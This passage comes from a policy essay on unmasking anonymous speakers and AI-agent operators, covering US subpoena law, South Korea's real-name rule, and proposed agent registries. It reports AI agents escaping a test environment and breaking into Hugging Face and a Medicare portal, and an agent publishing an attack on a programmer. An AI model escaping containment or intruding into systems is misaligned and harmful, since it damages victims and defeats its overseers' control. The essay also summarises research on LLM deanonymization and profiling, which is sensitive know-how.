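4. **Balancing.** The judge weighs the speaker's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the plaintiff's need for the name. The opinion, which Justia reproduces, tells judges to do this case by case.

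Dendrite failed at the evidence step because, as the Digital Media Law Project explains, it could not show that John Doe No. 3's messages had harmed it. He therefore stayed anonymous.

The Delaware Supreme Court shortened the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). Someone calling himself "Proud Citizen" had written on a newspaper's website about the "obvious mental deterioration" of Patrick Cahill, a town councilman. A lower court had ordered disclosure of the writer's identity because Cahill was suing in good faith. The Supreme Court reversed because almost anyone can sincerely believe that an insult is defamatory. It kept the notice and evidence steps. It dropped the requirement to quote the statements, because a plaintiff has to do that anyway to prove his case, and the separate balancing step, because the evidence requirement already balances the two sides' interests.

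Cahill had to produce enough evidence for a jury to find in his favour, but only on points he could prove without knowing who the speaker was. A politician who sues for defamation must normally show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The court did not require Cahill to show this at this stage, because he could not do so without knowing the speaker's identity. He lost because no reasonable reader would have taken the insult for a statement of fact.

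The two tests can give different results when the plaintiff has a good case. Suppose an employee breaks a confidentiality agreement by anonymously revealing that her company hides safety defects. Under *Cahill* the company gets her name if it can prove the breach. Under *Dendrite* a judge could still refuse to order disclosure, for example because the company could protect itself without knowing who she is.

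The shop in Leeds would have an easier time getting a name in New Jersey than Dendrite did. In 2008 somebody broke into a hospital's internal network and sent its employees defamatory messages, and a trial judge applied *Dendrite* strictly to protect the intruder's name. Fisher, writing for the appeals court in *Warren Hospital v. John Does* (2013), held that this was a mistake. Hacking is conduct rather than speech, and so is sending in sixty false photographs. An agent that publishes an attack on someone, as MJ Rathbun did, is closer to the speakers the test was meant for. But if its operator neither ordered the post nor read it, it is hard to say whose speech the test would protect.

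### When the government wants the name

A federal grand jury is a group of 16 to 23 citizens who decide whether to charge somebody with a serious crime. Prosecutors issue subpoenas in its name at their own discretion. Bonnie Greenberg, a former federal prosecutor, said in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026) that a prosecutor asks a legal assistant to type up the subpoena and has somebody serve it. Some agencies can also issue administrative subpoenas, which an official signs without a judge or a grand jury.

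| | Who approves it first | What the requester must show | Must anyone warn the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dendrite* | A judge | Evidence for each element, then balancing | Yes |
| *Cahill* | A judge | Evidence for each element provable without the name | Yes |
| Grand jury subpoena | A prosecutor | Nothing, unless somebody challenges it | No |
| Agency subpoena | An agency official | Nothing, unless somebody challenges it | No |

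Grand jury subpoenas are hard to challenge. Just Security's *Zero Evidence* explains that, under a 1991 Supreme Court decision, courts presume the subpoena is reasonable. Anyone who objects on grounds of relevance must show there is "no reasonable possibility" that the records will help the investigation. Greenberg remembered only one such challenge in her 37 years as a prosecutor, and it failed. For an agency subpoena, the judge asks whether the investigation has a legitimate purpose and the records are relevant to it, which is also a much lower standard than a search warrant requires.

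In practice, the government needs a warrant to read someone's stored messages, which means persuading a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Under federal law, it needs only a subpoena to get the customer's name, address, internet addresses, session times and means of payment, and it doesn't have to tell the customer. EFF points out that an administrative subpoena can't be used to obtain the content of communications.

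This difference goes back to the 1970s, when the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional right to privacy in records they have given to a bank or telephone company. On that view, the message belongs to its author and the customer record belongs to the company. The reasoning fits an ordinary telephone customer, whose name is in the directory and whose conversations are private. It doesn't fit a pseudonymous writer, because anyone can read the posts and only the name is left to protect.

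Some proposals would release the names behind AI agents through "due process" or on a "lawful order", terms that may not require a judge's approval. Clipper's key holders released keys only for wiretaps, which a judge had to approve in criminal cases. In the United States, a registry that promised to obey any valid legal demand for a name would have to comply with subpoenas that no judge had seen. The protection for operators therefore depends on which legal process the registry's rules require.

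### Subpoenas for critics of immigration enforcement

Since 2025 the US government has tried to identify many people who criticise or track Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Frenkel and Isaac (2026) reported in The New York Times that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, had sent hundreds of administrative subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord within a few months. Technology employees told them that DHS had previously used such subpoenas sparingly, mostly for crimes such as child trafficking. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of the requests.

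On 11 September 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent Meta subpoenas for records on Montco Community Watch, a pair of accounts that posted sightings of ICE agents in a Pennsylvania county. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Meta replied that the agency lacked the legal authority to demand the records, but later told the account owners that it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. The owners found lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. At a hearing in January 2026, a government lawyer argued that the department had the power "to investigate threats to its own officers or impediments to their officers". The department withdrew the subpoenas two days later.

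In another case, a retired man in Philadelphia read about the government's attempt to deport an asylum seeker to Afghanistan and emailed the government's lawyer, asking for "common sense and decency". About four hours later, DHS subpoenaed Google for his account records. Two agents and a police officer later came to his house to question him about his opinions. The ACLU's *Notice of Voluntary Dismissal Pursuant to Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(i)* (2026) records that DHS retracted the subpoena three days after he went to court. It was the fifth such case his lawyers knew of. A former Google official calls the practice "mooting and scooting", because a withdrawal ends the case before a judge can rule on whether the demand was legal.

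EFF's list of DHS demands since early 2025 has fifteen entries, some covering several accounts. With Bloomberg Government's account of one case, they divide as follows:

| Who objected | Entries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The user, in court | 7 | DHS withdrew 6, and 1 was pending |
| Only the company, by letter or questions | 3 | DHS withdrew 2, and the list gives no result for 1 |
| Nobody, as far as the list shows | 5 | Companies disclosed data in 3, and DHS withdrew 2 |

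Companies handed over data only where nobody is known to have objected. T-Mobile did so on the day of the demand, which left its customers no time to object. But the sample is skewed, because EFF learns of most demands from users who sued or companies that reported them. The missing cases are likely to be ones in which the company quietly complied. Most of the 21 DHS subpoenas that Reddit received in the second half of 2025 appeared to be routine.

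### From agency subpoenas to a grand jury

Grand jury subpoenas replaced two of the six demands that DHS withdrew after a court challenge. In one case, ICE sent Reddit a summons under a customs law on imports and tariffs after a user commented on a post about an immigration officer in Minnesota. The user asked a court to throw it out. The user's lawyer stated in *Declaration of Matthew Kellegrew* (2026) that a government attorney emailed him on 27 March to say that DHS was rescinding the summons, so the case was moot. Four days later a grand jury subpoena went to Reddit. The Intercept (2026) obtained a copy, which gave Reddit until 14 April to provide a wide range of personal data.

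The user's lawyers had challenged the summons under a demanding constitutional test. A government inquiry that intrudes on free speech must have a "substantial relation" to a compelling public interest, according to the Civil Liberties Defense Center's *Reddit User Pushes Back Against Illegal DHS Surveillance*. No court decided whether the summons met that test. In June 2026, however, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal court in Washington refused to quash the grand jury subpoena or open the proceedings to the public, according to the Civil Liberties Defense Center's *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026). The user appealed, and by October the case was before the appeals court (Trujillo, *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users*, 2026).

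In November four more users sued to stop what prosecutors call Investigation 18. The ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) counts at least 35 grand jury subpoenas in the investigation and suggests that the real number is much higher. Recipients include Bluesky, X and Meta. Naham (2026), in *Pirro's use of 'bad-faith' subpoenas to investigate Trump admin 'critics' must stop*, describes the plaintiffs as a state employee, a retired prosecutor, a college student and a retiree. They want the court to declare the investigation unlawful for everyone it has targeted or will target.

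ICE denies trying to suppress speech. A spokesperson said the agency "investigates all credible threats towards its employees, officers and families" (Robinson 2026, *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*). Officials have also argued that publishing an officer's home address or other personal details puts families at risk.

Some of the posts use violent language. ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) quotes one plaintiff's post about a shooting, "Burn ICE to the ground". *The Trump Administration Is Using Subpoenas to Identify Online ICE Critics* (Sellers, 2026) summarises the others. The retired prosecutor wrote of killing ICE and compared the feeling to a child's anger at annoying siblings, and the retiree said that an officer in a video should be put down like a rabid dog. The student posted mostly about football,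 with an occasional political insult, and the plaintiffs state in their filings that nothing appears on that account for the date the subpoena specifies.

The government can reasonably say that it cannot tell a threat from bluster without knowing who wrote it, since the same sentence is more likely to be a threat if the writer has just bought a gun. To convict, it would have to prove that the writer consciously disregarded a substantial risk that people would read the words as a threat, but it may begin an investigation with less. But this argument would justify unmasking the author of any furious post, and it does not explain the student's subpoena. The court has not ruled. The government's answer is due on 14 December 2026 and the hearing is on 6 January 2027.

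### Hearing the other side

Grand jury subpoenas are hard to fight, but Just Security counts at least 16 that courts blocked or prosecutors withdrew during the second Trump administration. Boasberg himself quashed two in March 2026. Prosecutors had demanded records from the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and he found that they wanted to pressure its chair to cut interest rates or resign. The board had the president's public remarks about its chair as evidence of that motive. But the Reddit and X users did not know which offences the grand jury was investigating, and it is very hard to show that records are irrelevant to an unnamed crime.

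The closest case to a demand for a whole register arose in Fulton County, Georgia, where prosecutors subpoenaed the names, home addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses of thousands of people who had worked on the 2020 election. In July 2026 a judge appointed by President Trump quashed the subpoena. The time limit for charging any crime from that election had run out, so the government had little need for the names, and releasing them might discourage people from working on future elections. The county's election board, which held the list, had objected to the subpoena. Its objection protected everyone on the list, including people who would never have hired a lawyer.

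A judge's approval gave much less protection when the judge had heard only one side. That same month, the Justice Department was looking for the source of a leak to The New York Times and obtained subpoenas, signed by a judge, for telephone records, including those of one reporter's mother. According to Masnick and Cushing, a prosecutor later admitted in court that he had not told that judge the subpoenas concerned reporters, and called it an oversight. The department withdrew them during the hearing, under questioning by a second judge. In a statement to NPR (*Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge*, 2026), it complained that the second judge had kept core evidence in a national security investigation from the grand jury.

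Nearly all of these reversals came after notice, because people cannot fight a demand they have not heard of. Notice alone was not enough. Meta disclosed by default, so it would have handed over the information if the account owner was on holiday or could not find a lawyer within ten days. A registry could instead refuse every agency subpoena, and the agency would then have to drop the demand or persuade a judge. Refusing a grand jury subpoena is not safe, since it can bring fines or jail. The registry can still warn the operator, unless a court forbids it, and challenge the subpoena in court itself.

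### South Korea's real-name rule

In July 2007 South Korea began requiring people to prove their identity before posting on any website with more than 300,000 daily visitors, usually with the 13-digit resident registration number that the state assigns to every citizen. Users could still post under a nickname, but the site kept their real identity, and a person who claimed that a post had defamed her could ask an official committee for the writer's name and address in order to sue. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily visitors. The operators of AI agents are now being offered much the same arrangement, but South Korea applied it to most of a country.

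The effect on abuse was small. By the communications regulator's own count, malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total to 13.0% after the rule took effect. Daegon Cho and Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University found a larger drop, of as much as 30%, in swearing and similar language. The figures measure different things, so both may be right. The drop that Cho and Acquisti found came mainly from people who commented only once or twice, while frequent commenters, who presumably did most of the damage, hardly changed.

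Koreans could use foreign sites to avoid registering their real names. In 2009 Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube so that it would not have to collect identities, but Koreans could still post by choosing another country in their settings.

In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million accounts, in a country of about 50 million people, from SK Communications, which ran the Nate portal and the Cyworld social network. The stolen data included names, telephone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers. The real-name rule was partly to blame. Korean sites had been collecting these numbers for years before the rule took effect in 2007, but it obliged large sites to keep verifying people when they might have stopped. Koreans whose numbers leaked could not get new ones until 2017, after the Constitutional Court had ruled that the state must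 allow it.

In August 2012 South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the country's real-name rule for websites. It found no clear evidence that the rule had reduced illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. It also cited the burden on free expression, the exclusion of foreigners without a registration number, and the risk of leaks. It added that the police could already trace offenders by less sweeping means, such as their internet addresses.

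The authorities kept asking for names after the rule ended. Under a separate law, telecommunications companies could give investigators a customer's identity without a warrant, and in 2014 they handed over almost 13 million records. The large web portals stopped answering requests without a warrant because of a case involving one user, who had posted a clip in which the figure skater Kim Yuna seemed to avoid a minister's embrace. The portal Naver gave his details to the police, and in October 2012 an appeals court ordered Naver's owner to pay him 500,000 won, then about $450. The portals kept to their new practice after the Supreme Court overturned the award in 2016.

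In 2022 the Constitutional Court also faulted that law because it did not require anyone to tell people afterwards that the state had looked them up. Parliament added a duty to notify them from 2024. That August, many journalists and opposition politicians learned from such notices that prosecutors had obtained their subscriber details in January. This started a public argument that could not have taken place under the old law.

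### Verified accounts for sale

A register records who passed the identity check, but other people can steal or buy the use of that identity. Before the Korean rule began, thieves had already used stolen registration numbers to open large numbers of accounts in the online game Lineage. In China, which limited children to three hours of online games a week in 2021, traders rented out accounts that adults had verified, with one advertised at 33 yuan (about $5) for two hours. The games company Tencent took legal action against or sent warnings to more than 20 trading platforms. World, a project that gives people a digital proof of being a unique human, photographed their irises when it issued the credential but did not require the eye to be present when somebody used it. By 2023 its credentials had buyers, reportedly at $30 or less.

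Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked what sellers charged to pass the text-message check that many platforms use for new accounts. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 with a Russian number, $0.10 with a British one, $0.26 with an American one, $3.24 with an Australian one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. Russia, Australia and Japan all require people to show identification when they buy a SIM card, so a legal duty to register does not by itself make a false identity expensive. The difference among these three countries must come from how well sellers and the state enforce the duty, or from what a card costs.

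The price of a straw operator limits how much a shop can safely risk on a stranger's agent. Suppose a registered identity costs £50 on the black market and a shop blocks an agent as soon as it discovers fraud. Heron-41 made £5,400 before anyone noticed, more than a hundred times the price of the identity. If the shop had allowed a new agent only one £90 refund before an employee checked the photograph, the fraudster would have made at most £40, before paying for the headphones and the parcel service. With the same limit and a £200 identity, he would have lost money even if no court ever learned his name.

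## Proposals to register AI agents, 2024 to 2026

The idea of registering AI agents began with proposals to label them. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an early paper by Alan Chan and others, proposed that AI systems carry identifiers. It recommended only limited experiments, starting where a system could have a large effect, such as when it moves money or contacts people. A payment company might slow down requests from systems without an ID, but Chan and his co-authors wanted it to keep serving them.

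The next year Chan and colleagues distinguished an agent ID from identity binding. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent, with its own memory, tools and history, and may carry other information, such as the results of safety checks. If an agent creates several helpers and splits a harmful task among them, their IDs could show that they all came from it. Identity binding connects an agent, or something it did, to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a licensing authority's records connect a car's number plate to its owner.

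Chan and colleagues suggested that a trusted intermediary might keep the operator's identity, much as an internet provider keeps its customers' details and can share them in a criminal investigation. They left open who should be able to ask for the name and on what conditions.

Chan and colleagues also gave TRUSTe as an example of how certification can fail. TRUSTe certified the privacy policies of websites, often without checking anything, and they cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Agent registries that compete for operators' fees would have the same incentive to skip checks, because careful identity checks cost money and drive customers to less careful competitors.

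### The August 2026 proposal

On 8 and 9 August 2026, Hadfield, who had co-written the 2025 paper, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, hosted a workshop for 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Later that month Hadfield and colleagues published the design that the participants had worked out. It has five steps:

1. **Registration.** An operator registers an agent with a third-party registry, which ties the agent to a legal person.
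2. **Pseudonyms.** The agent receives pairwise pseudonyms, so that each business it deals with sees a different identifier.
3. **Profile.** The operator files an agent profile with the registry. It lists the models the agent runs on, how they did in tests, who provides the agent, who the operator is, and what the agent may do and on whose authority. It can include other details, such as what the agent is trying to achieve.
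4. **Checking.** A business decides how much it needs to know. It can ignore identity, confirm only that a pseudonym exists, or ask for particular items in the profile.
5. **Escrow.** A neutral third party keeps sensitive data, including the link between pseudonyms and operators. It discloses some or all of the data under due process of law if the agent has caused harm.

The design needs no new law or government body, since companies could begin with existing standards. Requirements would be stricter for riskier acts, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or making biological materials.

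An agent's profile holds more than its operator's name. If it records the agent's goals, anyone who steals the file or obtains all of it by court order learns those too. The shop in Leeds needs only the name of heron-41's operator, so it matters a great deal whether the escrow holder releases the whole file or only that name.

A business can also learn the operator's name without going to court. Hadfield and colleagues expect that somebody might ask an agent that is moving a large sum to reveal its operator. A bank or a shop could make this a condition of service, and the operator would have agreed to it in the sense that he could have gone elsewhere. If most businesses did the same, they could match their records by name, and the pairwise pseudonyms and the escrow would offer little protection.

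The proposal is a short article, and it leaves most of the rules for releasing a name unwritten.

| Question | What the proposal specifies | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | A "neutral third party" | Whether police and escrow holder answer to the same government, as with Clipper, and whether the registry keeps its own copy |
| Which court decides? | "Due process of law" | Whether a subpoena signed by an official is enough, and which country's orders count |
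| What must the victim show? | That the agent's actions caused harm | Whether a weak or spiteful claim can obtain a name |
| Does anyone warn the operator? | Nothing | Whether anybody can object to a forged or unjustified request |
| Must several holders agree? | Nothing | Whether one dishonest employee can look up a name |

The condition about harm is weaker than it looks. A court usually decides whether an agent caused harm at the end of a case, but the victim needs the name at the beginning. An agent can also cause harm without doing anything wrong. If an agent posts a review saying that a restaurant is dirty, it harms the restaurant, but under the *Dendrite* test the owner would not get the operator's name if the review is true.

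Clipper's release rules were also unwritten when the public commented on it, and that was the most common objection. The workshop's design has no timetable yet, so there is still time to write its rules first.

Pairwise pseudonyms also make some frauds harder to notice. Suppose heron-41's operator had sent one false photograph to each of sixty shops instead of sending all sixty to one shop. Each shop would see a new customer with one broken pair of headphones. Only the registry could tell that the sixty pseudonyms belonged to one agent, and it would not know about the refunds. Chan and colleagues count detecting an agent that harms several businesses among the main uses of an ID. The registry could detect such an agent if shops sent it the pseudonyms of suspicious customers, and it could cancel the agent's certificates without naming anyone. But it would then build up a record of where each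 operator shops, which pairwise pseudonyms were meant to prevent.

### Draft standards and their critics

Most sellers of identity products favour a rule that no agent should be anonymous. Inside a company, this is ordinary good practice. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared access keys, while only 21.9% gave agents identities of their own. If ten agents share a key and one of them deletes a database, the log shows only the key. An employer that names each agent can find the right one, and its staff lose no privacy because it already knows who they are. On the open web, the same rule would reveal to every shop who its customers are.

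The technical standards are unfinished. Otsuka and colleagues compared the main ones in April 2026 and found none that covered an agent's identity from its registration to its retirement. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, lets a person give software limited access to an account. It works well for a single handover. But if the consultant in Toronto authorises heron-41 to spend £6,000, and heron-41 creates a helper that may only upload photographs, the shop that receives a photograph would have to verify both handovers and check that the helper's permission is narrower than heron-41's. There is no widely used standard for verifying such a chain.

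Engineers were still working on this at the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan, who attended, describes a discussion of whether an identifier in OAuth refers to a program or to one running copy of it. A separate session dealt with tracing who delegated what to an agent. She points out that a service can often check that an agent has permission without learning who granted it. The pairwise pseudonyms in the August proposal would address her concern about services linking an agent's activities.

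*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) is a draft submitted to the IETF by an employee of 1id.com, a company that issues identities to AI agents. The April version expired on 16 October. The draft describes a worldwide register modelled on the internet's domain name system, with a central authority, several registry operators and competing registrars. Each identity is permanent and, where possible, tied to a security chip whose secret key cannot be copied. One chip supports at most one identity, so someone who wants a thousand identities has to buy a thousand devices. Agents without a chip may join at the lowest of five levels of trust.

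The chip makes false identities expensive, but its fingerprint is the same everywhere, so two services can match their records. Human operators are "accommodated but not required" in the register, so a court that traced an identity could find a piece of hardware and no defendant. Drake's remedy for bad conduct is reputation, which stays with the identity permanently.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, object to a central registrar on practical grounds. Agents split, multiply and disappear at machine speed, on platforms that do not trust each other and share no registrar. They propose that each agent derive an identifier from its own key and publish it in a shared database, usually a blockchain. Their scheme still links the agent to a responsible person, and it requires collateral in advance. Collateral would suit the shop in Leeds. If heron-41 had to leave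 a £5,400 deposit, the shop could recover its money without learning the consultant's name, although a neutral party would still have to judge the photographs.

If every bank and shop required a certificate, the register's owner could also exclude an operator from ordinary commerce by cancelling the operator's certificate. A government that controlled the register could silence a critic's agents this way without unmasking the critic. Drake's draft divides the register among many organisations so that no single one controls who gets an identity. It leaves monitoring behaviour to others, describing the register as "a birth certificate office, not a police department". If a shop trusted only one registrar, however, that registrar could still exclude operators from it.

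### Why would the dangerous register?

In 1993, critics of the Clipper chip expected criminals to buy phones without it. Similarly, an operator planning fraud can decline to register, or register through a straw operator. Honest operators may also stay away, because websites refuse many agents that identify themselves. Chen and colleagues conclude that identifying itself will remain a disadvantage for an agent until agents can prove what they are. To attract honest operators, a certificate would have to get an agent better treatment than it gets by posing as an ordinary browser.

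**Agents on open-weight models.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider, so a rule that binds only providers does not reach agents that use one. Banning such models would also prevent legitimate uses. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, it asked leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but their safety filters blocked the attack code. Its staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

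Hadfield and colleagues consider the possibility of an AI system running itself on poorly monitored computers with no person behind it. Nobody would register it, and a victim would have nobody to sue. One answer is to make the agent's business a legal person. Argentina's congress is considering a bill for companies that humans own and agents run, and Delaware has a similar proposal. A victim could then sue the company, but could recover no more than the company owned. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people might use such companies to offload their own liability.

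A copy of an agent can carry the same key as the original. If one person runs all the copies, the certificate identifies that person whichever copy acted. Unmasking the operator is harder when other people have the key. If a company sells an agent and every customer's copy signs with the company's key, a court learns the company's name and must then ask it which customer was responsible. If a thief copies the key, the register names the victim of the theft. A security chip prevents the key from leaving the device, but any number of copies running on that device can still use it.

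The proposed register would therefore best cover people with a business to protect. It would still be useful, since ordinary companies' agents also make costly errors, and customers who lose money to them need someone to sue just as much.

### Refusing unregistered agents

The best reply to the objection is that an agent, unlike a criminal with another telephone, usually needs something from a stranger. Shops can refuse to deal with it, banks can refuse to open an account for it, and companies that rent out computers can refuse to run it.

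Whether a shop will refuse unregistered agents depends on how many honest agents are still unregistered. Suppose it receives 1,000 orders a day from unregistered agents, 10 of them fraudulent. It makes £5 on each honest order and loses £90 on each fraud. Accepting them all brings in £4,950 and costs £900, so the shop would give up £4,050 a day by refusing. If honest operators gradually register and the 10 frauds continue, the shop would do better to refuse once fewer than 180 honest orders remain. More than four-fifths of the honest operators would have to register before the shop had a reason to require it, and until the shop does, they have little reason to register. A business that loses £1,000 on each fraud would refuse from the first day. Registration is therefore more likely to begin with banks than with shops, which fits the stricter requirements that Hadfield and colleagues suggest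 for riskier acts.

Slowing agents down is a milder measure. Heron-41 placed its sixty orders within a week; at one order a day, it would have needed two months. But an unregistered operator can start a new agent every hour, so the shop would have to apply a single limit to all unregistered agents combined, which would delay honest agents along with fraudulent ones.

The shop must also be able to tell which visitors are agents. Some agents already present themselves as ordinary browsers, and the shop's best response is to test everyone. Chan and colleagues suggest puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots, but note that these work only as long as agents behave differently from people. When the puzzles fail, the shop can exclude unregistered agents only by asking human customers to prove that they are human. A register of agents could therefore lead to identity checks on everyone, as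 South Korea's real-name rule did on large websites. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge the inconvenience to people who have to prove they are not AI.

An agent that no bank will serve may turn to cryptocurrency, where nobody checks identities or reverses payments. Hadfield and colleagues think that extending banks' identity checks to the whole economy would be burdensome. They suggest instead that AI companies train their agents to avoid cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. That training might restrain a runaway agent on a commercial model, but not a fraudster, who would give the instruction, or anyone who retrains an open-weight model.

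### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how people can trace an agent without a register. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some agents escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and the first comes from Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

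| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | The agents overload an internal OpenAI server. OpenAI cancels the credentials they had taken and repairs the flaw they had used. |
| 10 | An agent finds the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public data set. |
| 11 to 13 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and copy private data. |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
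| 17 | OpenAI, which is a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 | An alarm at OpenAI reveals that agents have been attacking OpenAI's own systems. |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacts Hugging Face, which has already replaced two of them because the intruder took them. |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

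Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the operator nine days after the first command on Hugging Face's servers and four days after the public announcement, without needing a court order. The companies compared their findings, and the credentials matched. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that appeared in OpenAI's records.

This success depended on luck and goodwill. The alarm of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI itself, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI then investigated and reported what it found, which a criminal would not have done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had earlier failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI's logs were detailed enough to reconstruct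 the intrusion almost hour by hour, but only after somebody had a reason to read them.

A register would probably not have helped Hugging Face. The agents used other people's credentials, so they never had to present a certificate. They also worked through a computer that an innocent customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. An order for the names behind those accounts would have identified the victims.

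Another victim waited much longer. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. A victim without useful evidence depends on the provider to notice the intrusion and admit it. Requiring providers to search their logs when a victim reports an attack, and to tell victims promptly, might have shortened both delays without putting operators' names in escrow.

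### Logs and payment records

Commercial providers already keep records that resemble an escrow of names. When an agent signs its requests as ChatGPT Agent, the signature identifies OpenAI, which has the user's account and usually his payment details. A court can order the company to produce these records. Such an order can expose what the user wrote as well as his name, but the shop may need both, because a registry can confirm only that heron-41 belongs to the consultant, and the provider's log might show whether he told it to fake the photographs.

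The shop may first need to find out which provider to ask. *CAPTA* (2026) tests a way for a website to recognise the model behind an agent by asking the agent a few questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. With four agents and seven models, the method identified the right model 94.1% of the time after one exchange and 99.73% after three. If the model is commercial, the shop then knows which company to ask, though not yet who the customer is. Identifying an open-weight model does not tell the shop whom to ask.

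Payments can also help identify an agent's operator. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and having fake accounts play it. Royalties have to be paid to someone, and that person can be found. In Leeds, the £5,400 went back to prepaid cards, and sixty pairs of headphones left the warehouse for another address. The card company and the warehouse might be able to help identify the operator, and a court can order either to do so. Payment records don't help with an agent like MJ Rathbun, which attacked a programmer's reputation and took no money.

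### Identification by AI

People can also use AI to find out who is behind a pseudonym. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave models the posts of pseudonymous accounts and had them look for the same person elsewhere. One test split a Reddit user's history into two parts and treated them as different accounts. In the best result, the models found 68% of the matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. For 1,000 accounts that each have a match, this means about 680 correct identifications and 76 wrong ones. A court would want more evidence before accepting any of them, but an angry customer or a hostile government might not.

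Once someone has a person's name, finding out more about them costs little. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built to investigate consenting volunteers using sources that anyone can search. It matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about family, relationships and location at one-eighteenth of the cost. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the agent cost $16 and the investigators nearly $300. Full reports cost about $100 each, and the 89 volunteers who read theirs rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. The agent worked out one man's home address from his family's email domain, which combined the initials of the street with the house number.

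Escrow does not protect an operator from being identified by a private search. Such a search does not need a judge's approval or the warning and chance to object that may come with a court order, and the person it identifies may never know. Even if the registry in Dublin followed every rule, the shop could still find the consultant through something he had posted under his own name years before.

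But the method depends on traces a person has left, and an agent's operator may leave few. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tests whether models can name the author of a single piece of writing. On anonymous peer reviews of scientific papers, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named 15% of authors. When the researchers removed reviews that a detector had flagged as AI-written, its score rose to 28%. On the flagged reviews, the models named only 1% to 4% of authors.

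Someone who writes his own angry posts about an immigration raid is therefore easier to identify than someone who has an agent write them. The retired man in Philadelphia wrote his own email, while the operator behind MJ Rathbun had the agent write and remained unknown until he chose to come forward. A register would give investigators far more new information about people like that operator than about people who do their own writing.

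## China's divided register of AI agents, 2026

The registry in Dublin keeps operators' names and pseudonyms in one file, so a thief or a dishonest clerk could read them together. In July 2026 the builders of a national system in China published a paper describing a register that divides such information between government agencies. One agency knows who the operators are but not which agents they run, and another knows which agents share an operator but not who that operator is. The builders call this split-knowledge binding.

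Nearly everything public about the system comes from that paper. Its first author is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong company that helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that runs it. The other authors work for state bodies involved in the project. They disclose these interests and admit a good deal, but the system is closed, so outsiders cannot check their description.

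### Three state bodies

China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, runs a national service that verifies people's identities online. According to *什么是网号、网证？* (2026), an explainer in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, websites, hospitals, exam boards and transport services were trying it out in July 2026. A website may not demand identity details from someone who uses the service unless another law requires those details or the person agrees. If a website has to verify someone's identity but doesn't need to keep the details, it receives only the result of the check.

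The State Information Center (SIC), part of the government's economic planning agency, holds the records that link agents to each other and owns most of the joint venture that operates them. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages the .cn domain, gives each agent an address.

Red Date had already worked on a similar scheme for people, called RealDID. The company's *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024) presents the police ministry's earlier identity platform as the national infrastructure for checking identities. A user passed a real-name check on that platform and could then publish a public key on a blockchain, according to South China Morning Post's *Blockchain-managed IDs arrive in China with new government-backed scheme*. The register of agents also links the person to the software.

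### Registering an agent

Suppose that heron-41's operator is a consultant in Chengdu and that she registers it in China.

1. She opens SIC's app, which sends her to the police ministry's identity service. The service checks who she is, partly with a face scan that tests whether a live person is in front of the camera.
2. The service tells SIC that she is a real person and gives it a pairwise pseudonym for her, say 7731. It will always give SIC the number 7731 for this woman, but it gives every other organisation a different one. It does not send her name.
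3. SIC issues her a personal identifier, say P-52.
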